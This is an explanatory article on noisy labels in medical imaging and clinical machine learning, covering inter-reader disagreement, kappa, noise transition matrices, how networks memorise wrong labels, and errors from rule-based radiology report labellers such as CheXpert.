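# Noisy labels in medical imaging and clinical machine learning

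## What label noise is in medical data

In supervised machine learning, a program learns to predict answers from examples that already have an answer attached, called a label. Label noise is any difference between a case's recorded label and the true state it should record. For example, an X-ray might be marked "pneumonia" when the patient never had it, or a tumour might be outlined a few millimetres too wide. Medical datasets contain a good deal of label noise because their labels come from clinicians' judgement, from software that reads clinical reports, or from records that hospitals keep for other purposes. In *Deep learning with noisy labels*, Karimi, Dou and colleagues (2019) called the notion "elusive and not easy to define" in medical image analysis, since researchers had used it for several kinds of flawed label.

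### A chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a hospital team wants software that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. The team gathers 10,000 old images, each labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and splits them into three sets. Most go into the training set, which the team uses to train a deep neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers that turns an image's pixels into a probability of pneumonia. During training, the computer runs small batches of images through the network and compares the resulting probabilities with the labels to compute the loss, a single number that is large when the probabilities are far from the labels. It then adjusts each of the network's numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the training set is called an epoch, and training may last for dozens of epochs. The team uses the second set, the validation set,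 to compare settings and decide when to stop training, but not to adjust the network's numbers. It uses the third, the test set, only at the end, to measure the accuracy it publishes.

If the training, validation and test sets take their labels from the same source, they share its errors, so a model that learns a wrong labelling convention can be scored as correct on the test set. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, points out that this procedure assumes each case has one true class, which annotators assigned and the model recovers. Gitau finds the assumption defensible, but adds that 94% accuracy on a test set does not mean that the model matches clinical reality 94% of the time. When the task is to outline an organ or a lesion, each pixel is labelled as inside or outside, so a boundary drawn slightly off mislabels a strip of pixels while the rest stay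 correct.

The team cannot look up the true state directly, so it chooses a reference standard, the best available method of deciding the true state, and judges labels and models against that. For a suspicious mole, the usual choice is histopathology, the examination of a tissue sample under a microscope. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that histopathology, the gold standard in dermatology, achieves only moderate agreement. It still provides information that a photograph lacks, so *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023) warns against looking at the image again to correct labels that came from biopsies or follow-up visits. For example, an amelanotic melanoma, a skin cancer without the usual dark pigment, can look mislabelled when the label is right.

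### A slip, an ambiguous case, or the wrong quantity

Some wrong labels are simple mistakes, as when a tired radiologist clicks the wrong box for an obvious pneumonia. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a review of 60 studies, lists fatigue, distraction, uneven expertise and data-entry errors among the causes of wrong labels. A second competent reader would catch most simple mistakes on clear cases, so more reading time improves the labels.

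More reading time helps much less when the case itself is ambiguous. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studied dermatologists who had to name a skin condition from images, without the questions and further tests they would normally use. The paper distinguishes uncertainty caused by the labelling process, which better training, better tools or more readers can reduce, from uncertainty that remains because the image does not contain the answer. The two are hard to tell apart from the labels alone. In a collection of everyday photographs with about 50 annotators per image, the paper identified 178 test images where annotators probably disagreed because of the image itself. When three readers split two to one, a hospital team cannot know whether the dissenting reader made a mistake or saw something real.

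Ambiguity also makes label noise hard to define. A patient with a hazy X-ray either had pneumonia or did not, and a later CT scan might settle the question, so a true state exists even if the X-ray does not reveal it. The true state is less clear in Gitau's example of multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. The diagnosis depends partly on whether plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow, and these cells range continuously from normal to highly abnormal. Gitau argues that when two haematologists disagree about a borderline cell, neither is simply wrong, because they apply slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. Labelling such a cell by majority vote discards the information that it was borderline.

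Some labels accurately record something other than the condition of interest. A billing code records what the hospital charged for, and a radiology report records what the radiologist thought worth telling the doctor who ordered the film. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) measured the gap on 1,000 chest X-ray studies by having one group of radiologists read the images and another read only the reports. In 239 studies the report counted as normal and the image readers disagreed; in 194 the report counted as abnormal and the image readers found nothing. The two groups disagreed on 43% of the studies, even though no software was used to read the reports. The sample leaned towards reports with findings and image readers also make mistakes, so the figure does not carry over to an ordinary clinic. But mistakes alone can hardly explain a gap that wide.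 Part of it comes from omissions, because a finding that the report leaves blank typically becomes a negative label, according to *VisualCheXbert* (2021). If a radiologist reports a new pneumonia but omits an enlarged heart already known from last month, the dataset records a normal heart. The report doesn't contain the missing finding, so the team has to go back to the image or accept that its model predicts what radiologists write.

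### Kappa: agreement beyond chance

Disagreement between readers, such as two radiologists who read the same chest X-rays for pneumonia and reach different conclusions, is often the only visible sign of label noise. Kappa is the usual measure of this disagreement.

| | Reader B: pneumonia | Reader B: no pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: pneumonia | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Reader A: no pneumonia | 7 | 75 | 82 |
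| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

They agree on 85 images, so raw agreement is 85%. But two people who mostly answer "no" will agree often even if neither looks at the films. Reader A answers "pneumonia" 18% of the time and reader B 17%. If they gave those answers at random, both would say "pneumonia" on 0.18 × 0.17 = 3.1% of images and both would say "no pneumonia" on 0.82 × 0.83 = 68.1%, which makes about 71% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the remaining room that the readers actually fill:

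$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.850 - 0.711}{1 - 0.711} \approx 0.48$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. The kappa is low because, of the 25 images that at least one reader called pneumonia, both readers did so on only 10.

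Kappa depends on how common the disease is, so it is hard to compare across datasets. If both readers had called pneumonia on 42 images and neither had on 43, with the same 8 and 7 split, raw agreement would still be 85%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.70. Kappa also doesn't measure correctness, since two readers with the same training can make the same mistake. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement among more than two readers.

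### The transition matrix and the types of noise

Researchers analyze and simulate label errors using a transition matrix, which gives the probability that a case of each true class receives each recorded label. For the pneumonia classifier, the matrix has two rows and two columns. The numbers here are invented.

| True state | Recorded as pneumonia | Recorded as no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.80 | 0.20 |
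| No pneumonia | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Among 1,000 images of which 100 truly show pneumonia, this process misses 20 cases and wrongly marks 45 healthy patients. The noise rate, the share of labels that are wrong, is 6.5%. That sounds harmless, yet 45 of the 125 images on record as pneumonia, or 36%, are not pneumonia. A single noise rate can hide a great deal when the disease is rare. (Some papers put the true classes in the columns, so it pays to check before comparing two matrices.)

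Noise is symmetric when every case has the same probability of being mislabeled, whatever its class or appearance. The two error cells in the two-by-two table, 0.20 and 0.05, would then be equal. With more than two classes, the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes. Some experimenters draw the replacement label from all classes, including the correct one. The share of wrong labels is then lower than the published noise rate (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026, *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*). In a two-class task it is half the published rate, so "40% noise" means 20% wrong labels.

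The invented table is an example of class-dependent noise, also known as class-conditional or asymmetric noise. The probability of error depends only on the true class, so one table describes the whole dataset. A chest X-ray model usually predicts several findings at once, and *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) gives each finding its own two-by-two matrix, assuming that an error about one finding does not depend on whether another is present.

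Under instance-dependent noise, each image $x$ has its own matrix $T(x)$ instead of sharing a single table, so two patients with the same disease can face very different risks of a wrong label. The standard example, which *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) uses, is that a blurry X-ray is more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one. The same paper requires the two error probabilities for any image to add up to less than 1, which rules out labels that carry no information. For example, if a true pneumonia has a 0.5 chance of being recorded as "no pneumonia" and a healthy lung has a 0.5 chance of being recorded as "pneumonia", both labels are equally likely whichever state is true. Real labels may come close to this on the most ambiguous X-rays.

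This last type is the closest to how clinicians err, since they misread borderline films more often than obvious ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether human labeling errors depend on the individual image, using everyday photographs whose true labels were known. Three paid online workers labeled each of 50,000 images, and their errors depended on the image in a way that class-dependent noise could not reproduce.

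The best medical evidence that human errors concentrate on particular images comes from a dermatology experiment. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of network on a public collection of skin-lesion images and found that all five got the same images wrong far more often than independent errors would produce. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these difficult images and 80 control images that every network had classified correctly. Cohen's kappa between the dermatologists' majority diagnosis and the dataset's labels was 0.61 on the control images and 0.08 on the difficult ones. The difficult images may be hard to diagnose, or the dataset's labels for them may be wrong. Agreement among the dermatologists is cleaner evidence because it does not involve those labels, and it also fell, from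 a Fleiss' kappa of 0.456 on the control images to 0.275 on the difficult ones. Human error therefore seems to concentrate on particular images, though less than the Cohen's kappa values suggest.

Despite this, most methods assume class-dependent noise. One table has few entries, so a team can hope to estimate it, but a separate table for every image has far more unknowns than the data can determine without further assumptions. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) calls the assumption standard and reports that it has worked in practice even where the noise may vary between cases. Instance-dependent noise is also difficult to simulate convincingly. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) train a network on clean labels and use its probabilities to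 choose a plausible wrong class for each image. However, their algorithm selects which images to mislabel at random, regardless of appearance. With only two classes, there is just one wrong class to choose, so the procedure amounts to symmetric noise.

### Why networks learn the pattern first and the errors later

Ordinary training uses cross-entropy loss. The loss for each image is higher when the network gives the recorded label a lower probability, and these losses are averaged over all images.

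$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of images and $p_i$ is the probability that the network gave to the recorded label of image $i$. The loss for an image is 0.11 when this probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. If an X-ray is mislabelled and the network correctly gives the recorded label a probability of 0.01, that one image therefore adds as much to the loss as more than forty correctly labelled images at 0.9.

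*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) showed that a network learns mainly from the correct labels at first and memorises the wrong ones later. During training, each image pulls the predicted probability towards its label with a force proportional to the gap between the two. Suppose 100 similar films show true pneumonia, 90 of them labelled correctly and 10 wrongly. At the start the network gives every film a probability of about 0.5, so every film pulls equally hard, and the net force towards the correct label is 40. Once the probability reaches 0.95, the 90 correctly labelled films contribute a total of 4.5 and the 10 mislabelled ones 9.5. A simple model would settle at 0.9, where the two forces balance. A deep network has enough adjustable numbers to fit both groups, and it memorises the ten wrong labels by picking up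 details peculiar to those films, such as the position of a marker or the grain of the image. The paper proved that both phases occur even in a linear model, given enough input dimensions.

Earlier work had shown that deep networks can fit entirely random labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tested whether they treat real data the same way. They trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starting points. With real data, the network tended to get the same images right or wrong each time, a sign that some images fit a shared pattern and others do not. With random data, the differences between images were much smaller. More recently, Baygorrea and Gomes measured how a network first learns the correct labels and later memorises the wrong ones, using handwritten digits with 20% of the training labels wrong. After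 five epochs, their network predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images. Test accuracy peaked at 97.3% around the sixth epoch. By epoch 200, the network had memorised 98% of the wrong labels and test accuracy had dropped to 85.5%, compared with 98.5% for the same network trained on clean labels.

Networks do not always fit correct labels before memorising wrong ones, and digits with evenly scattered errors are the easiest case for this account. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that, on arithmetic tasks, networks memorised the wrong labels faster than they fitted the correct ones when every update used the whole training set. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) studied a common arrangement in medical imaging, where a large pretrained network stays fixed and the team trains only a small classifier on top. The losses of correctly and wrongly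 labelled images overlapped by 53% with 20% symmetric noise, and by 61% when 40% of labels had moved to a similar-looking diagnosis. Mislabelled images therefore did not stand out by their high loss, as they would if the network learned correct and wrong labels in distinct phases.

The force argument explains why clinical errors are the harder case. It relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones among similar images, which happens when errors are scattered. But if a dataset labels a heart normal whenever the report doesn't mention enlargement, the errors are concentrated in the kinds of cases radiologists tend to leave out. If they leave out most mild cases, most mildly enlarged hearts are labeled normal, and within the first few epochs the network learns to call mild enlargement normal, just as it learns any other pattern.

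## How much clinicians disagree when they label, and why

In their review, Wei and colleagues drew on six papers to report that clinicians disagree at rates from 5% to 40%. That range combines disagreement between readers with individual readers' inconsistency over time. Two of the six papers concern the same eye disease of premature babies, and the other four mainly develop machine-learning methods for coronary plaque, skin lesions and tissue slides, a disease of the ear bones, and narrowing of the spine. The percentages also depend on how many answers the readers could choose from and how many hard cases they saw. None of these percentages is a noise rate, because readers who agree can both be wrong.

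### Another reader, or the same reader later

*Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) measured how often pathologists disagreed with each other and with their own earlier diagnoses on 240 skin biopsies. Each of 187 US pathologists read 48 glass slides alone. At least eight months later, 118 of them reread all or most of the same slides without being told that the cases were repeats. The researchers grouped the diagnoses into five classes by how much further treatment each calls for.

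| First reading | Another pathologist gives the same class | The same pathologist gives it again |
|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary mole, mild atypia | 71% | 77% |
| II: moderate atypia | 25% | 35% |
| III: severe atypia, melanoma in situ | 45% | 60% |
| IV: early invasive melanoma | 46% | 63% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 77% | 83% |
| All readings | 55% (kappa 0.42) | 67% (kappa 0.57) |

Atypia means abnormal-looking cells that are not cancer. Pathologists disagreed with themselves on 33% of readings and with each other on 45%, so most of the disagreement remained when the same pathologist read twice. Labels from one reading by one pathologist have this instability too, but the dataset has no second reading to compare, so it stays hidden.

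The test set had far more difficult cases than a clinic would. Class I made up 10% of it, against 83% of such biopsies at a large US health plan. After reweighting to that mix, Elmore and colleagues estimated that a panel of three experts would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses, call 8.0% too severe and call 9.2% too mild. The panel would confirm far fewer diagnoses in the rarer classes, only 26% in class II and 35% in class III. A team using an unselected archive would therefore see about 82.8% of diagnoses confirmed, but the rate would be much lower if the team enriched its data with borderline lesions.

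Breast biopsies follow the same pattern. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared 6,900 readings by 115 pathologists with diagnoses that three experts had agreed on. The pathologists matched the panel on 96% of invasive cancers, 84% of ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts), 87% of benign biopsies and 48% of atypia, or 75.3% overall. Many pathologists were frustrated that the study seemed to imply that nearly a quarter of readings might be wrong, according to *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, a roundtable in the laboratory trade magazine CLP. The overall figure probably does overstate error in ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately made atypia and carcinoma in situ 60% of the test set. This objection applies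 less to the figures for each diagnosis. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier work in which pathologists re-read their own cases six months later and repeated 92% of invasive, 84% of in situ and 53% of atypia diagnoses, which is close to their rates of agreement with the experts.

### Retinal images, EEG, psychiatry and clinical notes

Retinopathy of prematurity is an eye disease that can blind premature babies. Doctors base treatment largely on whether the vessels at the back of the eye are wide and twisted enough to count as "plus disease". In *Automated diagnosis of plus disease in retinopathy of prematurity* (2024), experts agreed with each other on 79% of gradings on average, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points.

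An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Interrater Reliability of Experts in Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges in Electroencephalograms* (Jing, Herlopian and colleagues, 2020), eight specialists judged whether each of 13,262 waveforms was an epileptiform discharge, a brief spike between seizures that points to epilepsy. Pairs of specialists agreed on 72.4% of waveforms, with a kappa of 0.487. When the question was only whether a whole recording contained any discharge, they agreed on 80.9% of recordings, with a kappa of 0.694. (These are Gwet's kappas, which estimate chance agreement differently from Cohen's.) The researchers had grouped near-identical waves and kept one from each group, so unusual shapes counted for more than they would in a real recording.

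Other EEG studies report much higher agreement, mostly on easier questions or with fewer readers. *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists* (Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues, 2021) found 97% agreement on seizures, including prolonged ones, across 1,528 recordings. Two neurophysiologists reached kappas of 0.87 to 1.00 in *Characteristics of electroencephalographic changes after hemispheric disconnection surgery* (2026), but their 64 recordings came from 16 patients who had all had the same type of operation. A low figure is weak evidence of disagreement between readers when the pattern is rare. In *Interictal and seizure‐onset scalp electroencephalographic patterns in malformations of cortical development* (2026), agreement was excellent for isolated discharges and close to zero for several patterns that hardly occurred in the 34 recordings.

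*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies of agreement in psychiatry and in reading chest X-ray reports. Psychiatrists diagnosing major depression reached a kappa of 0.28 in field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders. Those trials measured test–retest reliability, so some of the disagreement may come from patients who described themselves differently in a second interview. Clinicians who looked for pneumonia in written chest X-ray reports reached only 0.085. Their disagreement over the reports adds to the gap between report and image that the 1,000-study comparison of radiologists found.

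Agreement was nearly as low on intensive-care notes. In *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues (2026) asked five clinicians whether the writer of each of 300 notes thought the patient was improving, deteriorating or neither, or gave no opinion. Fleiss' kappa was 0.186, and all five gave the same answer on only 32 notes.

### Why readers differ

Missing information is the simplest cause. In both biopsy studies the pathologists saw one slide per case, whereas in practice they can sometimes examine more slides, order special stains or ask a colleague. The clinicians in Nagoor and colleagues' study had to infer an opinion that the note's writer may never have stated. The strongest correlations between two clinicians' answers were 0.48 to 0.66 for notes from the last day or so before a death, compared with 0.32 to 0.39 for notes from other periods. Writers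 probably state their opinions more explicitly when a patient is dying.

Unclear instructions make readers answer slightly different questions. The melanoma study gave pathologists 56 diagnostic terms and no definitions, and they used an average of 10 different terms for each biopsy. For one slide, 36 pathologists used 18 terms. Grouping the terms into the five classes removed much of the difference in vocabulary, since many terms imply the same treatment, but pairs of pathologists still disagreed on 45% of readings. Better definitions might reduce that further, and 96% of the pathologists thought a standard scheme would improve care. Similarly, the pneumonia study that reported the 0.085 figure concluded that medical training alone does not produce agreement.

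Clinicians disagree partly because their expertise differs, but experts also disagree with each other. In the breast study, pathologists disagreed with the panel more often if they read fewer breast cases a week, worked in smaller practices or worked outside academic centres. The panel's three members were internationally recognised specialists, yet before discussion all three agreed on only 75% of the biopsies. Their separate readings matched the final consensus on 80% of atypia cases, compared with 48% for the other pathologists, but the panel's figure is inflated because its members wrote the consensus themselves. Evidence about which readers err is scarce. *Factors associated with interobserver variation amongst pathologists* (2024), a systematic review on abnormal thickening of the womb lining, found eight eligible studies, and only two described their pathologists in any detail.

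Fatigue and slips are hard to observe directly, but repeat readings put a rough limit on them. A pathologist should enter a diagnosis against the wrong slide about as often with an obvious melanoma as with a borderline mole. On the second reading, pathologists changed 17% of their class V diagnoses and 23% of their class I diagnoses, and some of those changes must have been reconsidered judgements. Such slips can therefore explain only part of the 65% of class II diagnoses that changed. Tiredness may still do more harm on subtle cases, where a reader has to notice a small detail.

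The remaining disagreement is real subjectivity, and much of it comes from where readers draw a line. The vessels in a premature baby's eye range continuously from normal to severely twisted, and *SmartPlus* (2025) attributes the wide variation among experts mainly to their different cut-points between levels of abnormality. Jing and colleagues tested the same idea on EEG. They trained one statistical model to estimate the probability that a wave was a discharge from measurements of its shape, such as its height and the steepness of its slopes. They then set a separate threshold for each specialist, above which the model would answer "yes". The model matched the specialists' answers with a median accuracy of 80%, and training a separate model for each specialist did no better. The specialists seem largely to share an idea of what a discharge looks like but differ in how sure they must be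 before they mark one. The answers the model failed to match could include slips, or reflect features of the wave that the measurements left out.

### Eleven consultants and sixty cases

Sylolypavan and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between labellers carries over to models trained on their labels. They randomly selected 60 hourly snapshots from the intensive-care records of a Glasgow hospital, each recording the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen level in the blood, blood pressure and heart rate. Eleven consultants independently graded every snapshot from A (fairly stable) to E (severely unstable). The researchers then trained a separate random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer, on each consultant's grades. In internal validation on the Glasgow cases, they report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383 for agreement among the 11 models.

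The researchers then ran the 11 models on 2,600 snapshots from a hospital in Bern, half taken in the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half in the last hour before a death. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Consultants normally look at the trend over several hours, so the researchers repeated the test on 1,064 patients with five hourly readings each, using single decision trees. They averaged the five predicted grades, giving later hours more weight, and converted the average into "discharged", "died" or neither, with strict or lenient cut-offs.

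| Bern data, Fleiss' kappa between the 11 models | Patients discharged alive | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| One snapshot | 0.174 | 0.267 |
| Five hours, strict cut-offs | 0.211 | 0.326 |
| Five hours, lenient cut-offs | 0.294 | 0.579 |

The models agreed less about discharge than about death in every version. This fits the intensive-care notes, where clinicians also agreed most when death was near. The researchers warn, however, that the consultants gave few E grades, which limits conclusions about deaths.

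Sixty cases is a very small training set, so some of this divergence must come from the training and not from the consultants. Consultant 8 gave grade E to only one snapshot, and consultant 2 gave it to six. Each tree in a random forest typically learns from 60 cases drawn with replacement, which leaves any one case out of about 36% of the trees. Consultant 8's model therefore had only one patient from whom to learn about severe instability, and more than a third of its trees may have been trained without that patient. It graded 1.5% of the Bern snapshots E, compared with 11.2% for consultant 2's model. On cases held out of training, the models matched their own consultant's grade only 50% to 77% of the time, so two models could disagree about a Bern patient on whom their consultants would have agreed.

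But small samples are unlikely to explain most of the divergence, because the consultants had already disagreed about the 60 snapshots, to a degree the paper describes as similar to the models' disagreement in Bern. Agreement measured by Fleiss' kappa fell from 0.383 in Glasgow to 0.236 in Bern, and small samples and the change of hospital could both have contributed to that drop. Other learning algorithms gave comparable results, but they all trained on the same 60 cases. The study did not include a useful control, which would be to train 11 models on resampled versions of one consultant's grades, so that any disagreement among them would come from the training alone. No consultant graded the same snapshot twice either, so the study cannot separate steady differences in judgement between consultants from a consultant's inconsistency.

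The study's evidence for selecting experts before combining their labels is weaker than its main scores suggest. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 on the Bern snapshots, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model trained on the majority vote of only those consultants whose grades a model could reproduce well scored 0.438, better than almost every individual consultant's model. The researchers conclude that a team should check whether each expert's labels are learnable before combining them. But the Bern data had no A-to-E grades, so they counted A as a prediction of discharge and E as a prediction of death, and B, C and D always counted as wrong. This scoring rewards labels that use A and E, and a vote among 11 people tends to remove an A or E that only a few of them chose. With the lenient cut-offs, the selected group's advantage was only slight.

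The researchers also doubt that there is a "super expert" whose labels a team could simply adopt. They did not know which consultants were senior, so they tested whether models that reproduced their own consultant's labels well also did well in Bern. The correlation was 0.51 for single snapshots but −0.51 for the five-hour data with lenient cut-offs, so this proxy cannot settle whether seniority helps.

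### When the label is an outline

Readers who outline an organ or lesion can disagree about where its edge lies, and one reader may mark a lesion that another leaves out. Büttner, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning*, simulated disagreement about edges using boxes around calculus (hardened plaque) on dental X-rays. Three simulated annotators each labelled a third of the images, one with accurate boxes, one with boxes that were too small and one with boxes that were too large. The researchers chose the size of the errors rather than measuring it in real dentists.

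Overlap between two outlines is usually measured as intersection over union, the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either. If two annotators draw boxes around the same centre, one with 1.3 times the true area and the other with 0.7 times, the overlap is 0.7 ÷ 1.3, or 54%. A common rule accepts a detection when the overlap reaches 50%, so these two annotators would only just count as having marked the same object. Slight differences at the edge reduce overlap most for small lesions. Two circles with the same centre and radii of 20 and 21 mm overlap by 91%, whereas circles with radii of 5 and 6 mm overlap by only 69%.

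Two radiologists' outlines can overlap almost completely even when one of them misses a lesion. If both outline the same 1,000-pixel tumour identically and only one also outlines a 20-pixel tumour, their overlap is 98%, although they disagree about whether the patient has one tumour or two. The same problem arises when specialists label signals such as EEGs. In *Interrater reliability of interictal EEG waveforms in Lennox–Gastaut Syndrome*, a study of a severe childhood epilepsy, three specialists judged 1,350 events and disagreed most often about whether a waveform was present at all. They still agreed well on whether a recording came from a patient or a healthy child.

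### Should a dataset keep the disagreement?

The grades of consultants 2 and 8 give a good reason to keep disagreement in the data. A model could reproduce either consultant's grades well, which suggests that each applied a fairly steady rule. Yet the two models agreed only weakly with each other in Bern, with a kappa of 0.27. The consultants also seemed to weigh the evidence differently when deciding that a patient was stable, with consultant 4 relying most on the noradrenaline dose and consultant 2 on the oxygen supply. Sylolypavan and colleagues argue that such differences may be valid and clinically useful, and that removing "noisy" labels, using noise-tolerant algorithms or taking a majority vote can erase them. A yes-or-no EEG label likewise doesn't show whether four of eight specialists marked a wave or all eight did.

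Clinicians still need categories because a patient gets one treatment. Under the scheme in the melanoma study, a surgeon has to choose between cutting out a further rim of skin of less than 5 mm for class II, 5 mm to 1 cm for class III, and at least 1 cm for class IV. According to the breast study, patients and their doctors likewise need a specific diagnosis to judge the risk of cancer and decide what to do. According to an editorial quoted in CLP's *Study examines diagnostic accuracy pathologists interpreting breast biopsies*, breast disease runs along a continuum, but prescribing treatment requires categories.

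These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a team can store every reading and still apply a cut-off when someone has to act. The melanoma researchers propose something similar for clinical reports, which would give a single diagnosis with a standard statement that pathologists vary on such lesions. Whether a disagreement carries any information depends largely on whether the readers would give the same answers again. The EEG specialists' thresholds were consistent enough for a model to recover them, but pathologists who diagnosed moderate atypia repeated the diagnosis only 35% of the time, so keeping their readings as distinct expert opinions would mostly preserve inconsistency. To find out how consistent its readers are, a team has to show some cases to the same reader twice.

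## Labels extracted by software or taken from patient records

Reading cases twice is practical for a few hundred patients, but not for the large public X-ray collections. MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, holds 377,110 chest X-rays from 227,835 studies. A study is one examination, often with a front and a side view. At one minute per report, a radiologist would need about 3,800 hours to read the reports once. The makers of most such collections therefore used a report labeller, software that turns the text of a clinical report into labels. The software can misread a correct report, which adds another source of error.

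### How a rule-based labeller works

The best-known example is the CheXpert labeller, which Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues built for *CheXpert* (2019) to label 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital for 14 items: 12 findings, such as pneumonia, plus "support devices" and "no finding". It reads only the Impression, the short summary at the end of a radiology report, and not the more detailed Findings section.

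The program first searches the Impression for mentions of each finding, using a long list of phrases that radiologists compiled. The word "infection", for example, counts as a mention of pneumonia. The program then analyses the grammar of the sentence and checks each mention against three groups of rules, first for uncertain phrases that contain a negative word, then for plain negations, and finally for the remaining uncertain phrases. The first rule that matches decides the class, and a mention that matches no rule counts as positive.

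| Wording in the Impression | Rule that matches | Class |
|---|---|---|
| "cannot exclude pneumothorax" | uncertainty, tried before negation | uncertain |
| "no evidence of pulmonary edema" | negation | negative |
| "may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema" | uncertainty, tried after negation | uncertain |
| "moderate bilateral effusions" | none | positive |

The order of the rules matters because a negation rule for "exclude" would otherwise mark "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air around the lung) as negative. Finally, the program combines all mentions of a finding into one label. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if every mention is negative. If the radiologist never mentioned the finding, the label stays blank, and most teams later treat blanks as negative.

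### Where each step fails

Irvin and colleagues tested the labeller on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real instances it detects. A perfect score is 1. Averaged over the 14 items, F1 was 0.948 for finding mentions, 0.899 for recognising negation and 0.770 for recognising uncertainty. For pneumonia, F1 was 0.992 for finding mentions but only 0.750 for recognising negation.

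*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a MIMIC-CXR report that the labeller marked as positive for pneumonia, although the radiologist had concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". "No" belongs grammatically to "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid), so probably no negation rule applied to "pneumonia" and the program used its default label. Programmers can add a rule for each wording they notice, but they have to write new rules for another language. The *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023) reached F1 scores between 0.624 and 0.981 for negation, depending on the finding, but only 0.353 to 0.725 for uncertainty.

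Hedged wording causes problems even when the program classifies it correctly. In CheXpert's training set, 4,576 studies have a positive label for pneumonia and 15,658 have an uncertain one. Anyone training a yes-or-no classifier must decide how to treat the uncertain studies, and counting them as positive raises the share labeled positive from 2.4% to 10.8%. Hedging also varies between radiologists. *CLEAR* (2025) notes that more conservative radiologists may choose "uncertain" where the evidence suggests a finding is likely.

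Radiology reports omit findings for several reasons. For *VisualCheXbert*, a radiologist reviewed 500 Stanford studies for which other radiologists had labelled the image and the report separately. In 101 of them, the image was labelled positive for an enlarged heart and the report negative. Some of these were intensive-care patients whose heart had not changed since earlier films. In other cases, the reporting radiologist described the heart under Findings but left it out of the Impression. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had radiologists label these two sections of the same MIMIC-CXR reports separately. The two sets of labels agreed with an average kappa of 0.31 across four common findings, so the choice of section alone can change many labels.

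The report also covers the whole study, while a classifier usually trains on single images. A small amount of fluid around the lung may show only on the side view, yet the front view receives the same "pleural effusion" label. MIMIC-CXR has about 1.7 images per study, so a large part of the collection consists of images that share a report.

Most of these errors recur because the program misreads a given sentence the same way every time. If it mistakes a sentence for a sign of pneumonia and one radiologist ends every normal report with that sentence, hundreds of healthy patients are labeled as having pneumonia.

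### Why most positive labels for a rare finding can be wrong

Suppose a labeller detects 90% of the cases that have a finding (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those that do not (its specificity). If the finding is present in 2% of 10,000 cases, 200 cases have it and the labeller marks 180 of them. It also marks 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490 cases. Of the 670 positive labels, only 180 are right:

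$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.02}{0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.018}{0.067} \approx 27\%$$

The same labeller looks very different on a common finding.

| Share of cases with the finding | Correct positive labels | False positive labels | Positive labels that are right | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 5.5% |
| 40% | 3,600 | 300 | 92% | 7.0% |

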